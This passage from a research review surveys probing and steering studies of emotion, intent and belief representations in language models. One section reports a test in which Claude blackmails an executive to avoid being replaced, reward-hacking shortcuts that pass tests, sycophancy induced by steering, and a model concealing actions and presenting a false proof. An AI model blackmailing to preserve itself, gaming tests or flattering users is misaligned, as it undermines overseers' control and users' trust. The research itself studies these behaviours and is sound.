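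The ban on naming the emotion is a limited safeguard because other words can still reveal it. A story about a bounced rent cheque and a pawn shop, for example, suggests desperation even without the word "desperate". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied the same kind of ban to new stories about twelve emotions and represented each story as an average of fixed word vectors, which ignore context and word order. On new topics, a classifier using these averages chose the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Reading the right emotion from such stories is therefore not evidence of an abstract variable.

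In the Anthropic study, Sofroniew and colleagues first wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from an unemployed person with an eviction notice. The vectors for the implied emotions responded strongly, but word vectors might also do well on these messages. The study's better evidence comes from messages that differ very little in wording.

The next test is harder to pass by vocabulary alone. A cheerful user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is a safe 1,000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. Early layers showed no clear difference in emotion at the digit that differs. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, especially just before the reply. This activation therefore depended on combining the number with the rest of the message.

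Negation gave a similar result. Early layers responded to an emotion word in much the same way whether the user mentioned feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, activity was near zero when the emotion was negated but still strong when it wasn't.

In another pair of messages, the user says their marriage has been going well in one and badly in the other, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. On the shared words, early layers hardly differed between the two messages, but late layers still differed. Just before the reply, the "happy" vector was much more active when the marriage had been going well.

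These tests use small numbers of hand-written messages. They show that the vectors can track meaning when the wording barely changes, but they don't measure how often the vectors fail to do so.

They also suggest that early layers encode the emotional tone of the words themselves, and that later layers combine that tone with context. The later layers appear to do this first for the phrase the model is processing and then, from the middle of the network onwards, for the words it is about to produce.

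### Whose emotion?

In most conversations the user's emotion and the tone of a good reply are similar, so a high score could reflect either. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, a user plans to drive all night without having slept, and in another, a user complains that Claude's last answer was useless.

They compared activity at the punctuation that ends the user's message with activity at the last token before the reply and found a correlation of only 0.11. They then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply. Average activity over those tokens had a correlation of 0.87 with activity just before the reply and 0.59 with activity at the end of the user's message.

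The same vector measures different speakers' emotions at different points. If a user complains about deleted files, the "angry" vector at the end of the message mostly indicates how angry the complaint is. A few tokens later, it indicates how angry Claude's reply will be. A monitor that used the second value to measure the user's mood would often be wrong.

The researchers conclude that the vectors encode whichever emotion is most relevant to the current or upcoming words. Even during the user's message, that emotion can differ from the user's mood. The user with the dangerous dose was cheerful, but the "terrified" vector rose.

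When a text mentions two people, the model can represent their emotions separately. The researchers wrote sixteen texts in which two people have different emotions. When a later phrase, such as "her", referred back to one of them, the representation of that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while that of the other person's emotion stayed low. This partly answers Zhang and McCoy's objection that a direction for anger would not record whose anger it is.

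The researchers also built new vectors from dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether that speaker was the human or the AI assistant. The same was true of the vectors for the other speaker's emotion. The current-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles to the other-speaker vectors. Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced much the same vectors. Claude thus appears to have one variable for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other party, with no special variable for itself or for the user, though the researchers can't rule out that they missed one.

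The variable for the other party's emotion may also represent how the speaker would react to that emotion. When the researchers steered this variable towards anger after a plain greeting, Claude apologised, and when they steered it towards fear, Claude offered reassurance. Steering the variable for the current speaker's emotion made Claude express the emotion instead. The results were not always sensible. When the researchers steered the other party's variable towards surprise, Claude wrote a welcome to a luxury car dealership.

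### The search for a lasting mood

The emotion vectors change from phrase to phrase, whereas a person who has had terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a variable that encodes a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else.

They generated dialogues about 15 emotions, each with an introduction that described how a character felt, and trained a logistic probe on the character's turns. On dialogues set aside for testing, the probe identified openly expressed emotions with 71.3% accuracy and hidden ones with 76.0%, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Accuracy was 82.6% when characters discussed other people and 38.6% when they discussed a neutral topic.

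The probe was barely active on natural documents, however, and the passages with the highest scores had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues, which the test dialogues shared. A lasting mood might still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The model might also not need to store one, since attention gives it access to the relevant part of the conversation whenever the emotion matters.

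The search did find vectors for emotions that a situation implies but the speaker does not express. The one for anger is active when someone with reason to be angry says they are not. It is also active in Claude's calm replies to users who criticise it, while the ordinary "angry" vector is not. The researchers interpret this as a representation of deflecting an emotion rather than as suppressed anger, because steering with these vectors makes fictional characters deny what they feel.

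### Changing what Claude prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude uses the emotion vectors by having it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important was rated 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people was rated 583. Activities tended to be rated higher when the "blissful" vector was more active on the words describing them (a correlation of 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74).

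The researchers then steered with emotion vectors on the words for only half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win about 77% after the rise and 15% after the fall. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that best predicted Claude's preferences also changed them most when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85.

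The correlation between vector activity and preference was about equally strong at every layer the researchers checked, but steering had a large effect only in the middle layers, so those may be where the model uses the information.

The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the steering was so strong, at half the typical length of the activations. The researchers also had Claude describe some of the activities while steering it. With "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, Claude called defrauding elderly people delightful. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it described brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some of the changes in rating may therefore come from Claude losing track of what the activity was.

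### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The later experiments used much weaker steering. In the blackmail test, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

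They also studied reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. They gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a program that adds up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a shortcut formula could pass the tests but would fail on other lists. The table shows the share of attempts in which Claude blackmailed the executive in one scenario, and the share in which it used the shortcut, with steering at strength 0.05.

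| Steering | Blackmail | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven programming tasks, increasing the strength of "desperate" steering from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. The same increase in "calm" steering lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

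These effects depend on the emotion, so they are not just caused by disturbing the model. Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both made blackmail less common. Steering toward "angry" made it more common at first, but stronger steering made it less common because Claude exposed the affair to the whole company and so gave up its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and Claude then showed few moral reservations.

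Without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as Claude considered how few minutes it had left and decided on blackmail. In the programming task, the vector's activity rose after failed tests and fell once the shortcut worked. Variants of the blackmail scenario that activated the vector more strongly tended to produce more blackmail.

It is unclear how much of the 22% blackmail rate is due to this vector. Steering away from "desperate" reduced blackmail to zero, but it lowered the vector's score by a fixed amount instead of holding it at a neutral value. A model might be unusually cautious at such low scores even if desperation had little effect on its ordinary behaviour. Directional ablation would be a better test.

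The tone of Claude's writing did not reliably show these changes. When the researchers steered it away from "calm", Claude cheated while writing in capitals and asking whether it was supposed to cheat. But it could cheat just as often with composed reasoning when they steered it toward "desperate".

The third behaviour was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, while steering away from them reduced it but made the replies harsher. In one example, a user believes their paintings predict the future. Claude normally suggests coincidence and recommends a dated, sealed test, but with "loving" steering at 0.1, it called the paintings a profound gift.

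Chat training does not seem to have created the vectors. The researchers applied the same vectors to Claude before and after that training and found broadly similar patterns of activity, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Training made the "brooding" and "gloomy" vectors more active just before replies, and the "playful" and "exuberant" vectors less active. This fits Hollowell's finding that a model with no chat training has a similar arrangement of emotions.

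### Steering open models

Jeong steered nine open models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. A separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 comparisons. In GPT-2, raising the steering strength from 0.01 to 0.02 was enough to turn an angry continuation into one that the classifier no longer labeled as angry.

Stronger steering had different effects in different models. At a strength of 0.05, GPT-2 and the Gemma-2 models still wrote coherently, the Gemma-3 models repeated words, and the Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models became incoherent. The Qwen models also inserted Chinese words related to the emotion. Jeong added the vectors at every layer at once, so these strengths are not comparable with Anthropic's. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) allows for differences between models by using, for each one, the strongest steering that shifts the valence of the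 text while keeping it coherent.

Valence and arousal can also have separate effects. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that steering along an arousal axis changed how often models refused requests but hardly changed the valence of the text. Refusals rose or fell almost steadily as the steering strength changed. However, steering toward either positive or negative valence also raised arousal.

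### Emotions or situations?

In stories, desperate people have usually run out of options, so a vector built from those stories might encode the situation rather than the emotion. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that this could explain Anthropic's results. On this view, the "desperate" vector works because it roughly matches a variable for something like "no acceptable way out and little time left". Using the same story topics for every emotion does not solve the problem, because even among stories about an eviction notice, the desperate tenants will tend to be the ones with nowhere to go.

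Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the stories may have affected their vectors. To check this, they steered Claude with various emotion vectors and asked it what had just happened. Claude did not describe events from the stories, which suggests that the vectors do not encode particular plots, though they could still encode more general kinds of situation.

There is evidence of such mix-ups in another model. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to identify emotions in a Llama model. The top feature for boredom promoted words such as "waiting", the one for excitement promoted "festival" and "concert", and the one for confusion promoted "street" and "sidewalk".

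Peiris relies mainly on Anthropic's safety report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model repeatedly failed to prove a statement, and activation of its "desperate" vector rose. That activation fell when the model settled on a trivial approach, and activation of "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that satisfaction makes no sense here because the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied when they wrongly believe they have succeeded, so the episode fits both explanations.

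Peiris also notes that two findings in the same report seem to conflict. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely and those for negative emotions made them less likely, yet desperation, a negative emotion, came before cheating. Different negative emotions could have different effects, as nervousness and desperation did in the blackmail test. Peiris replies that if any emotion can lead to any behaviour, the theory is hard to refute.

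Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had analysed those episodes with sparse autoencoder features for concealment, among other tools, but had not reported the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, they would fail to capture something important about the behaviour. That result would still not show what the "desperate" vector encodes. A more direct test would use stories that separate the emotion from the situation, with some characters who stay calm when they have no options left and others who are desperate over something they could easily fix.

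### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it writes and acts in ways modelled on people influenced by an emotion, and that its representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they list differences from human emotion: Claude has no body, its emotion representations apply equally to any character, and the study found no lasting emotional state.

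Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object to the term on psychological grounds. In their view, an emotion changes how a person interprets a situation and reorganises how they think and act. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They accept that Claude picks up the emotional meaning of situations, but they see no such reorganisation. They also cite brain studies in which the same emotion produces different patterns across people and occasions, so they think a single consistent vector for fear looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

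Much of this dispute is about terminology, since Sofroniew and colleagues also describe their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts. But Goldenberg and Gross make one testable claim, that Claude's emotion representations do not narrow its attention, and they offer no measurement to support it. A transformer's attention depends on its activations, so steering with the "afraid" vector could change which earlier words the model draws on. Researchers could check whether this steering makes the model give more weight to the threatening parts of a message.

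## Do chatbots represent what a user wants?

Knowing that a user is angry about deleted files does not settle whether they want the files back or just some sympathy.

Before general chatbots existed, developers identified what a user wanted with intent classification. A classifier trained on labelled examples sorted each request into one category on a fixed list. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test that researchers still use, with 150 intents, such as transferring money or hearing a joke, and 100 training examples for each. A classifier that only counted words sorted 91.0% of the test requests correctly, and BERT, further trained on the same examples, sorted 96.9% correctly.

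*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) reached 97.2% with a small classifier on top of two sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The paper also introduced a harder set of 77 intents from bank customers and reported 93.4% on it. *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, 2026) reports 98.0% and 94.1% on the two sets, less than a point higher on each after six years.

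These accuracies are weak evidence about whether a chatbot works out what people want. Counting words is enough to achieve most of the accuracy, partly because many labels nearly repeat the request. In a banking example from *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), the request "My physical card is not working" has the label "card not working". The developer also chooses the distinctions in advance and trains the classifier to draw them, so its success is no evidence that a general model would draw them unasked. Classifiers also often fail to recognise requests that fit nothing on the list. Larson and colleagues included 1,000 of these, and the same BERT classifier recognised only 40% as outside the list. No system they tested recognised more than 66%.

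The categories also describe the user's task but not the purpose behind it. A message about deleted files would count as a fault report whether the user wanted a fix or sympathy.

### Recognition or critique

Kwon looked for communicative intent in general models that had no such list. Kwon used 60 things a person might have made, such as the birdhouse. Each appears in two messages that end with the same words, and only the opening clause shows whether the sender wants recognition or critique. Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, trained a logistic probe on seven pairs of phrasings, and tested it on the eighth.

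The probe read the activations just before the model would start its reply. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, its accuracy on unseen phrasings was 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. With shuffled labels, the best score at any of these layers was 61%. A classifier that counted words scored 48%.

The identical endings are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because attention can carry the wording of the opening clause to the last token. The unseen phrasings provide most of the protection. When the probe did not have to cope with new phrasings, it scored 100% even at layer 6, so the wording had already reached the last token by then. The later layers added information that also holds for other wordings. This is good evidence that the network computes something from the clause rather than merely copying it.

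The result held in six models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In each, the probe made no errors at its best layer, while word counting scored 46% to 48%. Chat training did not create the variable, since the probe was already 99% accurate on two of the models before that training.

Only the senders who wanted critique gave an instruction, such as "be blunt", so the probe might have detected the instruction rather than what the sender wanted. Kwon therefore added instructions to the recognition messages too, such as a plea to just celebrate. The probe's best accuracy in four models was then 96% to 100%. The accuracy of word counting rose to 69%, because requests to celebrate and to criticise use different words.

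### When the sender never says

In a harder version, the sender describes only their situation. For example, they say that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want appreciation, or that it is going into a portfolio, which suggests they want scrutiny. Probes identified the intent with 87% to 95% accuracy across the six models, compared with 65% for word counting. A probe trained only on the explicit messages also correctly classified all 23 messages that Kwon wrote without a template, such as one from a person who had been sober for six months and wanted to tell someone.

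Presents are a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe might be detecting warmth rather than intent. To check, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. It was 83% accurate in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would score 50%. When the training and test messages had the same tone, accuracy was 100%. Warmth can't explain the whole result, but in Llama the probe's advantage over guessing fell by about three quarters when the tone changed.

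The labels are another weakness, because Kwon decided what a person in each situation would want without asking any real senders. Someone who has made a present for their mother may want to hear about its flaws before wrapping it. A variable for "personal gift or professional work" would match the labels on most of these messages without representing what anyone wants. Peiris raised the same objection to the emotion vectors, and it is harder to answer here because the situation is the only clue to the intent.

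### From representing an intent to acting on it

Kwon tried to make Qwen2.5-3B act on the user's intent by steering it with the probe's direction at layer 30. When users wanted recognition, the share of replies that respected this by not offering feedback rose from 65% to 98%, as scored with a list of phrases that offer feedback. As a check, three people, including Kwon, labelled 60 replies without knowing which came from the steered model. By their majority vote, the share rose from 71% to 100%.

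The table shows the share of replies that respected a wish for recognition in all six models.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models show a clear gap between what a probe can read and what the model does. The other three leave little room for improvement. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Mistral-7B did better than the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The weaker models may tend to offer help more.

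The user's intent affects even the weaker models' responses. The two smaller Qwen models gave feedback to 77% to 80% of the people who asked for critique, but to only 35% to 40% of those who wanted recognition. Something in the network must produce that difference, and it could be the variable the probe reads. Ablating the probe's direction would test this, but Kwon only added the direction.

The steering was also very strong. At full strength in Qwen2.5-3B, the added vector was as long as a typical activation vector at that layer, which is twenty times the relative strength Sofroniew and colleagues used in the blackmail test. Steering at half of full strength raised the figure to 82%, and steering at one and a half times full strength made the text incoherent.

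Steering at full strength also made the models disregard requests for critique. In the two smaller Qwen models, the share of these requests that got feedback fell to between 7% and 12%. This should happen if the direction represents what the sender wants, because steering would replace the wish for critique with a wish for recognition. It should also happen if the direction merely suppresses offers of feedback. To test the second explanation, Kwon fitted another direction to the replies, separating those that offered feedback from those that didn't. Its cosine with the intent direction was only 0.09 to 0.13. This is weak evidence that the two directions differ, because a direction fitted to so few replies in a space of thousands of dimensions is mostly noise, and two noisy estimates of the same direction can be almost at right angles.

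Random directions are a better control. Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B toward critique and toward recognition on the same 24 messages. The model offered feedback in 17 replies when steered toward critique and 3 when steered toward recognition, a difference of 14. The largest difference among 48 random directions of the same length was 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 16 for the learned direction and at most 15 for a random one. Both margins are narrow, and Kwon had searched for the layer where the learned direction worked best and tried the random directions only there. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random direction matched the learned one on short replies. With replies of up to 100 tokens, the learned direction's difference in Qwen2.5-3B fell to 4, while a random direction reached 12.

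In a separate check, Kwon chose the layer and the strength using half of the objects and measured the effect on the other half. The share of replies that respected the wish for recognition still rose from 70% to 100% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Where steering failed

The difference of averages at layer 24 gave a direction that did not steer the model. Strengthening it tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon then switched to the logistic probe's direction and a later layer at once, so these results can't show which change mattered.

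The layer seems to matter. Steering with the logistic direction at layer 24, where the probe was already perfect, left the share of suitable replies at 67%, while at layer 28 the share was 100%. Kwon interprets this as a delay between representing the intent and using it, but concedes that probes often succeed at earlier layers than steering does, even for properties that a model acts on.

The contrast closest to the message about deleted files is between wanting support and wanting help solving a problem. In each message, a person describes a difficulty, and only the situation suggests which they want. Probes were 71% to 86% accurate across the six models, against 57% for word counting. But when the models were steered, the learned direction scored 6 in Qwen2.5-3B and 11 in Phi-3.5-mini on the same measure as before, while random directions reached 19 and 16. The intent can therefore be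 decoded, but there is no evidence that the learned direction controls the reply.

Steering worked better when people stated outright that they only wanted to be heard. Qwen2.5-3B respected this 70% of the time without steering and 98% with it. However, word counting scored 79% on these messages, so they provide weaker evidence about abstraction.

An explicit instruction worked nearly as well as steering in the original experiment. Telling Qwen2.5-3B to respect the sender's intent raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 93%. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%, apparently because it led the model to offer more help.

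### What a sentence encoder would add

Kwon worked alone and tested constructed messages on open models that are small by current standards. Probe results were similar on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but nobody has repeated the study on a leading chatbot. The 120 messages contain only eight pairs of phrasings, so a perfect score on them is closer to a perfect score on eight test items.

The comparison with word counting is the weakest part of the design. Kwon deliberately made the phrasings share few words, so a word counter was bound to do badly on a new one. But language models encode similarities in meaning, such as that between "flaws" and "weaknesses", and a classifier could use these to succeed on new phrasings without inferring anything about the sender.

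A fairer comparison would be to run the same messages through a separate sentence encoder and train the same kind of classifier on its output. If that classifier did as well as the probe, the chat model's activations would contain no more about the intent than a general summary of the message's meaning. If the probe did clearly better, the chat model would have computed something that the summary lacks, or at least made it easier for a classifier to extract. Kwon used a sentence encoder only to check the scoring of replies.

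In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on language models' activations to identify what a request requires, such as looking something up or changing a record. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified 94% correctly, compared with 84% for a classifier on the encoder E5 and 83% for word counting. They then tried all three methods on 220 requests with misleading words. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory check, but already states the number the user asks for. On these requests, the probe scored 60%, E5 37% and word counting 39%. The activations therefore held more usable information than either baseline captured, but misleading words still caused many errors.

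The choice of encoder matters because a small or old one is easy to beat. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a recent encoder that represents each text with 3,072 numbers, gave it the same text the language model had read, and required the probe to beat two different ways of encoding that text. According to the study, even passing this test shows an advantage only over the chosen encoders and classifiers. If an encoder matches the probe, the chat model might still represent intent, because the encoder could have inferred it too.

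A probe can also beat word counting by a wide margin but other baselines by much less. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted when a model's answers to physics problems depended on a shortcut. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the probe beat word counting by 0.11. It beat a simple measure of the model's uncertainty by only 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

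### Implied meaning and unstated goals

Other recent studies examine how models handle implied meaning, mostly without reading activations. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that larger models interpret implied meaning more like people do, and that people preferred replies from models whose prompts drew attention to such meaning.

Time to think can have the opposite effect. From "some students passed", most listeners infer that not all of them did. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested this kind of inference in 40 open models that can write out their reasoning before answering. In 30 of them, thinking made the interpretation of "some" or "or" more literal. In Qwen3-8B, the share of answers consistent with "not all" fell by 28 percentage points with unrestricted thinking, but rose by 37 points when Kou and colleagues stopped the thinking after 128 tokens.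 The reasoning tended to support the implied meaning at first and shift to the literal one later.

Thinking helped when the meaning depended on the situation, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on a test of indirect answers to questions. Not every model became more literal about "some" when thinking, and DeepSeek-V4 became less literal. These results come only from the models' answers, but they suggest that a model may also miss what someone meant by reaching the right interpretation and then abandoning it while reasoning.

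In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) looked for implied meaning inside four open models. For each of 121 pairs of weak and strong words, such as "some" and "all", Cho recorded activations for a sentence with the weak word, one with the strong word, and one that states the implied meaning, such as "Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun". The difference between the activations for the last two sentences gave a direction. Adding this direction to the activations for the "some" sentence made them more similar to those for the "not all" sentence.

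The arithmetic nearly guarantees that outcome, because moving a point toward a target usually makes it more similar to the target. Cho shifted recorded activations but never fed them back into the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shift would change what the models write. Cho also found that different words shifted by different amounts, in line with how readily people draw each inference. But Cho set the steering strength separately for each grade of word, so much of that pattern was built in.

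The source of the labels also matters for sarcasm. According to *CEI* (2026), classifiers trained on Reddit comments tagged "/s" learn signs of sarcasm that differ substantially from how speakers intend it. Researchers noticed this only when they had the writers' own labels of intended sarcasm. A probe trained on the tagged comments could have the same problem.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, studied goals that users leave unstated. In their example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, assuming that it will use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, causing an overdraft. They generated 500 formal planning problems, such as stacking blocks, in which a person has a false belief about the starting position. The model received the person's plan and some of their goals, and had to name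 all the goals.

Qwen3.5-27B found 44% to 75% of the missing goals, depending on the type of problem. It found all of them, without adding any false ones, in only 15% to 56% of problems. No model asked a clarifying question without being told to, though the prompt had asked for the goals directly. When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first, with another language model that knew the goals playing the user, the results improved greatly for some types of problem. Unlike Kwon's senders, the users in these problems had left evidence in the form of a plan, but the models still often missed part of what they wanted.

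### What other people believe

What a user wants often depends on what they believe, which may be wrong. Psychologists use a story to test whether children understand that people can have false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. A child who answers "the basket" has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts.

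*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that linear probes could read from a model's activations whether a character's belief was true, separately from what the model had learned from the story. Steering along such directions changed the model's answers to questions about beliefs. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar probe results for models that also process video, using characters in a simple grid world. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that these representations become more reliable in larger models. It also reports that irrelevant changes to the prompt can disturb the representation of a character's belief, while the representation of the facts stays fairly stable.

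*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used probes to locate the point in a conversation where one person persuades the other. In generated conversations, persuasion happened almost entirely in the last turn or two, while in human ones it happened most often around the middle. A probe trained on the generated conversations could therefore do well partly by detecting that the conversation is about to end.

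A probe that separates true beliefs from false ones may not be detecting anything about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared beliefs with two other things that can go out of date: a photograph of a scene that later changes and a line of Python code. The line "b = a.copy()" makes b keep the old values when a changes, while "b = a" makes b change too.

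Sahin and colleagues used activation patching on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one attention head at a time, with pairs of prompts that differed in whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. Heads in layers 29 to 35 had the largest effects, and largely the same heads mattered in all three cases. Their effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code. A later group of heads retrieved the answer. When the researchers changed the signal from the earlier layers, these later heads attended less to one location in the story and more to the other.

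Sahin and colleagues also took 22 heads that responded to false beliefs and steered them with directions from each task. On questions about beliefs, the direction from photographs shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 23.2 units, slightly more than the 20.9 units from the belief direction. The direction from code shifted it by 15.6 units. Transfer the other way was weaker. On questions about code, the belief direction had only 36% of the code direction's effect.

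The model therefore seems to have a variable for "this record no longer matches the world" and to use it for a character's beliefs, among other things. The variable is abstract, and the interventions show that it affects the answer, but "false belief" is too narrow a name for it. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has variables specific to beliefs. Kwon's variable could also be broader than its label. It might mark whether an assessment is relevant to the conversation, regardless of who wants it.

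### Failing to act on what the activations contain

The clearest measurement of the gap between what models represent and how they act comes from games, where researchers can calculate the best move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, against opponents with hidden strategies, cards or identities. In the simplest game, both players repeatedly choose A or B, and the opponent picks each with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. In four of the five cases tested, linear probes on the activations just before each move estimated the hidden facts more accurately than the models did when asked.

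Unlike Kwon's study, Sobotka and colleagues' included a baseline, an equally simple classifier trained directly on the information in the prompt, such as the payoffs and past moves. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A. It was near chance at identifying which of two types of opponent the model faced, and at finding the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. For those two tasks, the network must have transformed the information into a form that a linear probe can read.

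The models made poor use of the information that probes could decode from their activations. Playing the best reply to the opponent's decoded strategy would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Steering the models toward a different belief about the opponent moved their choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the belief into the prompt changed their choices more than steering did, but did not consistently increase their earnings.

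The 95% figure depends on the opponent's strategy, the one hidden fact that the simple classifier could estimate almost as well from the prompt. Counting the opponent's past moves would reveal nearly as much. The result shows that the models play badly even with information that is easy to obtain, and it would look much the same if they had no special variable for the opponent's strategy.

Similar failures occur when models have to cooperate. *ToMAS* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models could report what a partner believed, but scored 0% on the hardest simulated household tasks that required acting on that belief. The models had stated the belief in those tasks, so they failed after inferring it.

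## Do chatbots recognise harmful intent or only harmful wording?

A chatbot that refuses to help with a burglary could be reacting to the purpose of the request or to words such as "break into". The difference matters to people whose harmless requests sound harmful, such as a programmer who asks how to kill a process (stop a running program). Safety researchers have tried to settle the question with probes for harmful intent, which they treat in their datasets as a property of the request rather than the sender.

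### Ranking harmful requests above harmless ones

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports some of the most favourable results. The study covers 12 small open models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) from four families. The models in each family are a version without chat training, a chat version, and a chat version that other people had altered to stop it refusing requests.

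The fitting used 100 harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection and 100 ordinary ones from the Alpaca collection. For each prompt, Llorente-Saguer took each activation's highest value across all tokens, then searched for the direction that best ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. The test included three collections not used in the fitting. HarmBench and JailbreakBench supplied harmful requests, and XSTest supplied harmless ones that look dangerous, such as the question about killing a process.

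The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three harmful requests score 9, 7 and 4 and three harmless ones score 5, 2 and 1, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. The average across the 12 models was 0.982. Against Alpaca's harmless instructions, the average was 0.992 for new AdvBench prompts, 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench.

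A working filter also needs a cut-off, and AUROC doesn't show how well any particular cut-off works. In the small example, a cut-off of 6 raises no false alarms but misses the harmful request that scored 4. Llorente-Saguer found that when the cut-off allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, the direction detected an average of 79.7% of harmful ones.

The two figures fit together. Suppose that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. Then

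AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate = Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average. An AUROC of 0.982 corresponds to d = 2.97, which gives a share of 74%. AUROC averages over all pairs, and most pairs are easy. The 1% cut-off depends only on the highest-scoring harmless requests. The test had 750 harmless requests, so seven or eight of them determined where the cut-off lay.

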